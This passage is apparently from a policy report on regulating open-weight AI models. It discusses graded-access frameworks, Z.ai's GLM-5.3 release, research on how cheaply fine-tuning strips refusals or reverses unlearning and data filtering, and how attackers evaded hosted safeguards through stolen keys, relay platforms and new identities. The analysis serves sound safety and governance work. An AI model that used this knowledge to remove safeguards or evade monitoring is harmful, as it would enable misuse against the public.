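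He would ban models that fail the review. He argues that to use a banned model, people would have to find the weights on a platform like Hugging Face or rent servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He accepts that a ban would drive dangerous models underground without eliminating them. He wants cooperation with China to deal with developers and servers abroad. He would also require every model on the US market to pass the review, partly to give the government something to bargain with.

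MacCarthy is less convincing about what the review should test. Critics say testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. He replies that fine-tuning and distillation can defeat a closed model's safeguards too, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. But a closed model's host can still watch for abuse and close accounts. A common review would therefore have to test each model with its safeguards on and with them off, and weight the results according to how the developer plans to release it. Testing only with safeguards on would be too lenient on open models, and testing only with them off would fail some hosted models that are safe as offered.

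*Beyond the Binary*, a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that developers earn wider release by demonstrating safety. Most models could still go straight to open download. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let researchers with verified credentials download it, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Other researchers could experiment with it in an isolated sandbox without getting its weights. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and testing methods. The think tank wants common standards because one company can now publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In 2025, for example, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored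 higher on general benchmarks.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* adds hosted fine-tuning as a stage between ordinary hosted access and publication. Before publishing its two Inkling models, the company had four outside organizations test Inkling, and it fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. Those versions were no better at dangerous tasks than open models already available. The company admits it has not settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

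The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a reward for openness. The leading American developers have asked Congress for a safe harbor from antitrust liability so that they can cooperate against security threats such as theft and distillation of their models. The think tank would grant it to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations. This has the advantage of treating open models as a public benefit worth rewarding, which a license based only on danger would not do. But a fixed schedule could pressure evaluators to approve a doubtful model. The proposal would also have no effect on companies that don't want the safe harbor, which probably include most Chinese developers of open models.

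Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about much of this, but both opposed blanket bans in late July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent had just said that the government could sanction Chinese developers of open models. Anthropic argued that stopping American businesses from using such models would do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. In a joint letter, Nvidia, Microsoft and others conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but rejected prohibition as the answer.

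The two companies differ on what should happen before release. Anthropic wants mandatory tests for biological, cyber and alignment risks on all sufficiently capable models, and says they would have to be global to be effective. The letter supports rigorous evaluation but doesn't ask the government to require it, and calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". As the NTIA conceded, evidence of such harms may come only after release.

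### How the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework works

The most detailed plan for grading access came out in November 2026, from Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, and Z.ai, the developer of the open-weight GLM models. They wrote it mainly for developers, but a licensing authority could use much of it. It covers only open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best models, so most open releases fall outside it. They adapted it from an earlier framework that relied on checking users' identities, filtering requests and overseeing how people used a model, none of which a developer can do for copies that other people run.

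The earlier framework set "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings, in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. Tse and colleagues keep these lines and use four dimensions to judge how much risk a release would create:

- Deployment environment: where people run the model, and who oversees them. A host can apply the same limits to every customer, but people who download the weights may run them in a hospital, a bank or a private project, under different laws.
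- Threat source: whoever or whatever could cause the harm, including attackers, careless users and faults in the model itself.
- Enabling capability: what the model can do that makes a harmful plan possible, especially any step the plan could not succeed without.
- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through strong computer security or mandatory screening of DNA orders.

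The risk a release creates depends on environment, threat source and capability. A release crosses the threshold when that risk exceeds what society can absorb, which depends on resilience. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year might therefore be safe to publish later, once hospitals and power companies have improved their defenses.

Tse and colleagues recommend lower capability thresholds for open weights than for hosted models, mainly because publication gives everyone access at once. They divide a model's potential users into four groups. Ordinary users rely on published tricks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single server. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build other software around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to an AI developer's. A host can admit some of these people and exclude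 others. Once the weights are public, a professional team can remove the safeguards and post the altered model for ordinary users to download.

The framework also measures capability differently for open models. Evaluators can test a hosted model as customers will receive it, with its refusals and monitoring in place. With an open model, they should test the most that a well-resourced attacker could achieve by fine-tuning the weights. A regulator that tested open models this way and also lowered the threshold could count part of the danger twice, because the test result already includes what an attacker could add by removing safeguards and fine-tuning. The remaining reasons for a lower threshold are that more people have access and nobody oversees them.

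Anthropic takes a different view of the threshold. In its July statement, Amodei wrote that whether open models pose a greater risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Tests can show what a model can do, but no test is needed to know that a developer can't close the account of someone running the weights at home. Tse and colleagues are right to consider that from the start.

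The assessment places each model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have altered for malicious purposes | Publish the weights for anyone, with documentation and channels for feedback |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with protective measures by the developer and the platforms that distribute models | Release in stages, give access to vetted researchers and auditors, restrict access to particular uses, or host the model while deciding whether to publish |
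| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone release until a new evaluation |

If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, nobody can recall it, so other organizations have to limit the damage.

The condition for the green zone is stricter than it may appear. A developer could rarely rely on current safeguards to get a dangerous model approved, because a little fine-tuning can often remove them. It would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that society can cope with it.

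Under the framework, developers should also repeat the relevant tests whenever they change how they release a model. A licensing authority could adopt this rule to stop a developer from getting approval for hosted access and then publishing the weights without another review. Tse and colleagues also want developers to periodically assess the combined effect of successive releases, since many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. This would help with the problem of OpenAI's shifting baseline, which Özcan and colleagues raised.

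### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai had tried a staged release before the framework came out. On August 14, 2026, it announced GLM-5.3, made by further training GLM-5.2's base model. The *GLM-5.3* model card reports that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5. On CyberGym, which tests how well models find flaws, it scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of Fable 5's 83.8%.

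The release had three parts:

1. Selected security partners tested the model in controlled environments. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai kept the most sensitive hacking features for them.
2. Paying customers could use the model on Z.ai's servers while the weights were still private. Subscriptions started at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.
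3. Z.ai published the weights on August 28, after what it described as two extra weeks of safety evaluation.

Z.ai listed its protections as screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to refuse malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai could apply the screening and monitoring only on its own servers, so people who downloaded the weights got only the refusal training.

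The terms of use do little to replace the lost protections. They let people run GLM-5.3 locally, fine-tune it and use it commercially. Only organizations with annual turnover above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service must undergo a security review, as IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported. This requirement might affect a large cloud company, but not a criminal group running its own copy. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking...* (2026).

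The cost of running the model offers some protection. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a hardware minimum of 217 GB, far more than an ordinary laptop has. But people without that hardware may be able to rent a server or use an altered version that someone else hosts.

The two-week delay gave Z.ai time to examine an ability it had not fully expected and gave its partners a short head start, but it was probably too short for defenders to do much. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai listed 2,436 flaws that its GLM models had found in 269 open-source projects. Even if maintainers had already fixed many of them, other organizations would have needed time to install the fixes. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organizations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no date for lifting that requirement.

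Z.ai also announced the length of the delay before it had finished the evaluation. The model card reports capability scores but no results from those two weeks of safety testing, so outsiders cannot tell whether any finding would have stopped the release. Under the framework, full publication is appropriate only for a model in the green zone, so Z.ai would need to show that GLM-5.3 is acceptably safe even with its safeguards removed. Its lower score on ExploitBench is some evidence for that, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the announcement that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

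### One model under four kinds of access

An example with invented numbers shows how access affects the assessment. A model completes 5 of 100 simulated cyberattacks with its safeguards on, 40 with them off, and 55 after a skilled team fine-tunes it for hacking. The developer could offer this same model in four ways.

| Access | Deployment environment | Threat source | Enabling capability | Societal resilience |
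|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted hosted access: 50 security companies, safeguards off | The developer's servers; it sees every request and can cut off any user | A dishonest employee or someone with a stolen account | 40 | Rises if the companies fix flaws before attackers find them |
| General hosted access: anyone who signs up, safeguards on | The same servers, with many more users to watch | Members of the public, including people who know tricks for evading safeguards | 5, or more if the tricks work | More defenders can use the model, though it may refuse some of their work |
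| Gated download: 200 approved laboratories | The laboratories' machines; the developer cannot watch them or withdraw copies | The laboratories, and anyone who gets a copy from them | 55 | The laboratories can build their own defensive tools |
| Full release | Any machine, in any country | Everyone, from ordinary users to well-resourced actors | 55, and perhaps more as people share improvements | Any defender can adapt the model, but attackers get it on the same day |

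Moving from vetted to general hosted access mainly affects the threat source, because many more people can use the model. The capability they can reach falls from 40 to 5, because the developer turns on safeguards for the public. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

A gated download changes the environment, because the developer can no longer see what the 200 laboratories do with the model. It also changes the capability, because the laboratories can alter the weights, which raises the score from 5 to 55. Full release then mainly changes the threat source, from those laboratories to everyone.

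A gated download is valuable only while the laboratories that receive the weights keep them to themselves. If one of them leaks a copy, as someone did with Meta's first LLaMA model within a week of its release, the result is close to a full release. A regulator assessing a gated download should therefore consider the chance of a leak.

Hosted fine-tuning would come between general hosted access and a gated download. Customers might train away some safeguards, which would raise the score well above 5. But the developer could inspect their training examples and shut down a dangerous version.

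Suppose the regulator sets a maximum score of 30 for models that anyone can download. The model would then belong in the yellow zone. The developer could offer both kinds of hosted access, and perhaps a gated download under strict conditions, but could not publish the weights. If defenses improved enough over the next year, the regulator could raise the limit and allow full release of the same model.

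### Objections to grading access

The example is simple because only access changes. In practice a regulator would also have to compare different models, and the four dimensions have no common unit. Evaluators can score a model's capability, but they would have to describe threat sources in words and judge resilience from measures as different as public education and DNA screening. Tse and colleagues give no formula for deciding when risk exceeds resilience, and recommend a holistic judgment instead of a separate test for each dimension.

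That may be acceptable for a company reviewing its own model, but it is a weak basis for a license. Two regulators could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence, and a developer could not predict the decision before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. A licensing authority could reduce the problem by publishing a capability limit in advance for each type of danger and level of access. It could then consider resilience when it reviewed the limits, perhaps once a year, rather than for every application.

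Resilience is also difficult to judge because published weights can reach every country. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but an open release can have many. A regulator might decide that its own hospitals are well protected and approve the release of a model that criminals then use against hospitals elsewhere.

Z.ai's role in writing the framework is another reason for caution. Three of the eight named contributors work for the company, and the framework presents the GLM-5.3 release as an example of how to choose among forms of access. It states that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but it cites Z.ai's own announcement of August 14, which came two weeks before the weights were released and could describe only the company's plans. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which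 a Chinese developer publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. He may well be right, but he is not a disinterested observer because he gave feedback on the framework.

Still, much of the framework goes against Z.ai's commercial interest. A company that publishes its weights has little to gain from lower thresholds for open models, or from a rule requiring it to test them with the safeguards removed. Regulators can use the framework's categories without trusting its account of GLM-5.3, but they should not let developers decide which zone their own models belong in.

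Supporters of open models might also say that grading access amounts to refusing full release for frontier models. If people can strip out the safeguards, a model with a seriously dangerous ability may never qualify, however many stages come before full release. *Beyond the Binary* concedes that this could leave most of the world without access to some models. Grading could also be harder on small developers, because vetting users and hosting a model cost money. Z.ai could sell access while withholding the weights, but a university group without servers might have to choose between publishing its model and shelving it. A cloud company could host the model for the group, but this would increase dependence on large companies.

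The objection is partly right, and a regulator that grades access should admit that it will sometimes refuse publication. But the refusal need not be total or permanent, since the developer could still host the model and apply again later. The GLM-5.3 release points to the opposite danger, that a stage will end on a set date whatever the tests find. To prevent this, a license could state before the first stage what evidence would let the developer widen access and what evidence would require it to stop.

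## Whether safeguards survive once the weights are public

A regulator deciding when to allow wider access to a model has to know which safeguards will still work afterward. Refusal training was the only one of GLM-5.3's protections released with the weights, and it is cheap to undo. Since 2025, researchers have built more durable protection by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. People who have the weights and suitable data can undo that too, for less than $100 of computing in the two cases researchers have priced.

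### Why refusals and filters are weak protection

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In refusal training, a short later stage, the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests. This teaches the model to decline them but doesn't require it to forget the answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes the result as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

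Undoing refusal training takes little effort because the model doesn't have to learn anything new. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists several early demonstrations, including one in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200. Refusal training still has some value after release, since many users lack the skill or motive to remove it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

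A host's filters are usually programs separate from the weights that read each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. A developer can publish a filter alongside its model, as Alibaba and IBM have, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools valuable to release but trivial to disable. A criminal will leave the filter out, though a bank that runs an open model for its customers may well want it.

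Users can also weaken safeguards accidentally. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Beyond the Binary* adds that standard tests often fail to detect this. A company might fine-tune an open model on its own documents, unintentionally weaken its refusals, and then offer the model to the public through an API.

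### The gap between a safeguarded and a stripped model

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability between a model as its developer released it and the same model without its safeguards. No public test measures dangerous capability directly, partly because publishing one would be risky. The paper therefore estimates it by multiplying the share of harmful requests that the model complies with by its score on multiple-choice questions about related but harmless knowledge.

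Suppose a large model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of harmful requests. Its rating is the product of the two, 3.5%. If stripping its safeguards raises compliance to 95%, the rating becomes 66.5%, a gap of 63 percentage points. For a small model that answers 30% of the questions correctly, the same change in compliance would produce a gap of 27 points. These numbers are invented, but they show why the gap should grow as models learn more.

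The gap grew with model size in both families that Dombrowski and colleagues tested, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, which together ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. A test with the safeguards on therefore becomes more misleading as models improve. The measure is rough, because a model can score 25% on four-option questions by guessing, and answering such questions is very different from helping someone build a weapon. It is better suited to comparing two versions of a model than to deciding whether either is dangerous.

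### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. The developer trains the model to do badly on material from one field while keeping its performance in others. A common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal processing of that material toward random noise.

Models often look safe after unlearning until someone trains them further. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) applied one unlearning method to models with 800 million parameters. The models became much worse in fields such as virology and cybersecurity, but a small amount of further training reversed most of the loss.

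Some unlearning methods are designed to resist this, a property known as tamper resistance. Researchers often measure it in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. Inventors often report that their methods withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other teams attack the same methods, even the best hold for only several hundred steps. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The difference between inventors' and outsiders' results is a strong reason for a licensing authority not to rely on a developer's own test of its safeguards.

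### Keeping the knowledge out

An attacker cannot recover knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining collection. A milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the last phase of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

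The filtered models did far worse on questions related to biological threats, but O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in unrelated subjects. They then trained the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only after pretraining. To test whether safeguards could be lost by accident, they also fine-tuned models on Wikipedia articles. This did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly disabled "circuit breaking", a leading method applied after pretraining.

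But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a training run of 10,000 steps would cost only about $50 if the attacker already had a suitable dataset. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that computing is a minor obstacle and think the data may be the larger one. The researchers who made the dataset and tests used in such experiments spent over $200,000 on them, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. The difficulty of getting the data could well stop an individual, but probably not a state. Nobody has measured how much effort an attacker would need.

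In some fields, the data filtered out of a model's training is freely available. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of text, leaving out viral proteins. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others, and the effect was larger in bigger models. Training on the missing sequences, most of which are public, restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. They conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that controlling access to the models or the data may be necessary.

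### Whether stronger filtering changes the result

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training text instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the filtered model was as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents weakened the model much less, to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation.

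The figure of 7,000 describes how weak the model is before anyone tampers with it, not the effort needed to undo the filter. Rathi and Radford tested recovery separately and found that a model protected by filtering words and phrases needed 13 times as much retraining as one protected by unlearning.

A reasonable worry about filtering is that a model ignorant of a subject might not recognise which questions to refuse. In a test of this, the model trained with words and phrases filtered out refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one after refusal training, without refusing many more harmless requests. The model trained with documents filtered out did poorly, refusing harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

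Casper and colleagues suggested that developers might improve tamper resistance by working on it during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi tried this in *DETER* (2026), again using medicine as the stand-in. They filtered out medical documents and then, at every fiftieth step of pretraining, used some of the discarded documents to push the model away from predicting medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

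| Model size (parameters) | Documents filtered | Words and phrases filtered | Documents filtered, then unlearning | Documents filtered, with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, recovery took about 20 times as much text after suppression as after document filtering alone. This is a real advance, and the advantage grew with each increase in size. Yet every model recovered, and the largest suppressed model needed only 2.09 million tokens, which is about 1.5 million words, or 0.01% of what it read in pretraining. Recovery was less complete on medical exam questions, where the suppressed model still scored below the document-filtered model at the end of a longer test.

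Researchers disagree about whether filtering is harder to undo in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that the resources required rose steeply with size. In the table, the amount of text needed to undo document filtering falls slightly as models grow, though larger models use more compute to process each token. Rathi and Radford found that bigger models needed less retraining as a share of their pretraining. All of these models are tiny by current standards. The largest has 6.9 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as the biggest Llama-3 model. A frontier developer could not yet cite this research as evidence that its filter will withstand retraining.

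### Removable modules

Filtering leaves the developer with a model that can't help vetted vaccine researchers either. The developer could train a second model on the full data, but that would be very expensive. Roland and colleagues, from the company AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere, propose a cheaper way to get both versions. They add small modules to a network during pretraining and steer what the model learns about each sensitive field into its own module. Deleting a module removes most of the model's knowledge of that field.

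Researchers have trained models with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With a module deleted, the model closely matched one trained on filtered data, including in its resistance to a small amount of retraining, and one training run replaced five. A developer could therefore host the complete model for approved laboratories and publish the weights without the sensitive modules, which would suit a license that grades access.

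The method is also less affected by labeling mistakes than filtering is. When Roland and colleagues labeled only half of the training data, the filtered models did as well in the forbidden fields as an ordinary model trained with 85% of the computation, while the models with deleted modules did as well as one trained with 60%. Nobody has shown that the method works at frontier scale, or that the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

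### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use information it is given, which matters because many models now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and supplied each one with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the passages, but no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passages.

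O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model may add little for someone who can find the right document, since that person could just read it. This is fair for a single fact, but a model that could combine dozens of papers and work out why an experiment failed would add much more. Casper and colleagues note that no one has directly tested how well a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject does on complex tasks with a search tool, compared with one that knows the subject.

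Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behavior. It can keep a model from learning specialized facts that appear in few documents, but it does not reliably stop a model from being abusive or willing to help with crimes. Filtering can fail even on knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that a filter applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, and they suspect that success depends heavily on how a developer implements the filtering.

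Hacking may be the hardest case. The same understanding of software lets people attack a system and repair it, and Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open question for filtering. Roland and colleagues removed knowledge of cybersecurity, but they measured success by how poorly small models predicted research papers, which is a very different test from whether a capable programming model can break into a computer. GLM-5.3's unexpected gains were in cybersecurity. For now, a developer that wants to publish a strong programming model has little evidence that it could remove the model's hacking ability without losing its programming ability.

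### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues describe 16 open problems, several of which would make a licensing authority's work harder. There is no standard way to test tamper resistance. Results depend on the attacker's data and on small details of the retraining setup, so a safeguard can pass one test and fail a nearly identical one. Most studies cover only further training. Other changes to a model can also weaken its safeguards, but testing every possibility would take too many resources.

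A regulator would also struggle to confirm that a developer filtered its data as claimed. Cryptographers have designed proofs that a model's training left out certain data, but producing one for a model with billions of parameters currently takes far too much computation. The regulator would have to inspect the developer's records and data instead.

Developers have published little about whether their safeguards survive once the weights are public. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing the effects of tampering with the model, and none reported training a model to resist it. Some developers may have done more than they reported.

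Model cards, the public descriptions that accompany downloads, have similar gaps. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. About three-quarters had some safety information, but it was often a general warning that did not explain how the developer had tested the model or when its safeguards would fail. Many cards also left out whether the model was trained on another model's answers, which might reintroduce knowledge that the developer had filtered out of its training documents.

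### What an application could claim, and how to test it

The strongest claim an applicant could make is that its model would not be seriously dangerous even if a skilled team removed the safeguards and retrained it. This claim does not depend on the safeguards lasting, and outsiders can test it before release.

An applicant could also claim that its model lacks a particular body of knowledge, and that restoring it would cost at least a certain amount. The evidence supports modest versions of this claim in biology. But the cost is a weak barrier, because one person can pay to restore the knowledge and then share the resulting model with everyone else. A regulator should therefore compare the cost with the budget of the most capable group likely to try, rather than an ordinary criminal's. A barrier of $100, or even $50,000, would not justify publishing a model that could help cause mass deaths.

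Refusal rates and published filters deserve almost no credit in a decision about open release, and neither do unlearning results from a model that nobody has tried to retrain. They are still worth requiring, because they cost little and protect ordinary users. For the decision itself, a regulator could test the model as follows:

1. Before any testing, set the money, data and expertise that the imagined attacker has.
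2. Measure the model's dangerous abilities with its safeguards on and again with them removed, and record both results.
3. Fine-tune the model on ordinary business or academic text, then repeat the measurements to check for accidental loss.
4. Have an independent team try to restore or increase the dangerous abilities, using several different approaches. It should report the cost in money, including the cost of the data, since a number of training steps means little on its own.
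5. Give the model reference documents and search tools, first as released and then after the retraining in step 4. This combination defeated every defense that O'Brien and colleagues tried.
6. If the applicant relies on filtering, examine the filter and a sample of the data that passed through it, including any text that other models wrote.

The regulator should keep the details of steps 4 and 5 confidential. Maiwald and colleagues, for example, withheld their models, filtered data and retraining code because the material could help people reverse such safeguards.

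A public agency could afford to try retraining a small model many times, though the largest models would cost considerably more. A failed attempt to remove the safeguards would not prove that the model is safe. Outside teams have broken safeguards that their inventors thought durable, which is a good reason to leave a wide margin for error.

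## How much protection gated access gives

A developer that keeps its weights private can check who its users are, watch what they do, block requests, close accounts, repair faults and switch the model off. These controls have stopped some misuse and pushed some of it onto weaker models. They have also failed many times, but the developer can usually recover because it still controls the model. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which earns its money from hosted access, though its reports describe many failures as well as successes.

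### One model, two gates

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave a group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release. They were to use it to prepare their defenses (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). The program, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 partners. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June, when Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. Anthropic chose partners whose software would be catastrophic to lose. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

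A week later, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the public, and Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable's main protection is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When they flag a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, a less capable model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

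In October, Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants through three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The safeguards loosen as the checks get stricter.

| Tier | Who can apply | What they must show | User limit | Work it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organizations, and individuals with a paid plan | Identity or business registration; a description of their security work | None by default | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws |
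| Red Team | Organizations | Also evidence of professional security testing, and stronger internal controls | 75 | Authorized break-in tests, writing attack code |
| Specialized | Organizations | Also the authority to test critical systems; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government | 25 | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers |

In April, about 50 chosen organizations could use Mythos. By the fall, a freelance researcher could apply with a passport, a paid subscription and a description of their work, and expect an answer in about two days. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for the current version, still refers to "vetted organizations". A license that permitted "access for vetted users" would have covered both arrangements, so a regulator should approve the specific entry conditions and require a new application when the developer loosens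 them.

### Identity checks and vetting

Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address and registration number. These checks make it harder to open accounts in bulk and give investigators a name to start from, but they are weak evidence of what the person intends to do.

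Identity checks identify the account holder, who may not be the person using the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September report, describes criminals with suspected links to the extortion group ShinyHunters who stole a company's API key, the code that lets its software use Claude, and used it to attack other organizations for roughly three weeks. The verification program tries to prevent this by requiring keys to expire within seven days and banning them altogether in the higher tiers. Anthropic's software can enforce these limits, but for other requirements, such as background checks on staff, the organization only has to attest that it complies.

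A host learns more from vetting an organization's work than from checking a passport. A company that tests other firms' security can point to accreditation or to flaws it has found and published, which a criminal would find hard to fake. But a criminal could still gain access through any of a vetted organization's employees or contractors.

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location from information hackers had taken from another company. They reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, but they still had access two weeks later. The restriction failed to keep out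 hobbyists, and only their intentions prevented harm. But because they had reached a hosted model and had not taken its weights, Anthropic could shut them out once it found how they got in.

### What monitoring catches

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received 35,000 appeals. The bans cover every kind of violation, so they reveal little about catastrophic misuse. A more informative source, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), examines 832 of the accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, selected because it had enough detail about them. About two-thirds had used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% had used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the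 first six months to 56% in the second. OpenAI (2025) counts networks of abusive users instead of individual accounts, and had disrupted more than 40 between February 2024 and October 2025.

These figures exclude undetected misuse. More bans could mean that misuse is growing or that detection is improving, and a host with no monitoring would report no misuse. A regulator could get a better estimate by having testers misuse the model without warning the monitoring team. Suppose the host catches 30 of 50 testers and bans 300 real attackers over the same period. If real attackers are as easy to catch as the testers, there were about 500 of them, and about 200 went undetected. Skilled attackers are probably harder to catch, so the true numbers would be higher.

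The September report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organizations. Only one of the cases, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Fable was less than three months old and had been offline for nearly three weeks of that time, and some of its abusers may have escaped notice.

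What attackers did instead is better evidence. A researcher outside the US got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and sought help with experiments on making bird flu spread among mammals. All the exchanges were with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. The researcher still gained access, but the safeguards seem to have prevented them from getting the best help.

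Monitoring also depends on records. Anthropic keeps Mythos-class conversations for 30 days by default, but it exempts some customers with no-storage agreements. In another case, dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists and some with military ties, reached Claude through an unauthorized platform that used a no-storage service to hide what they asked. A host may also see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages. Requests that look harmless to each host could look alarming when seen together, which is a good argument for making hosts share what they find.

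Bans did little to stop the operator of the same platform. Anthropic found the platform in May 2026, after a classifier blocked a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The company banned every associated account and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The operator also began sending the biology questions Claude would refuse to more permissive models. Bans cause a determined group some delay and expense, and they work better when new identities are expensive.

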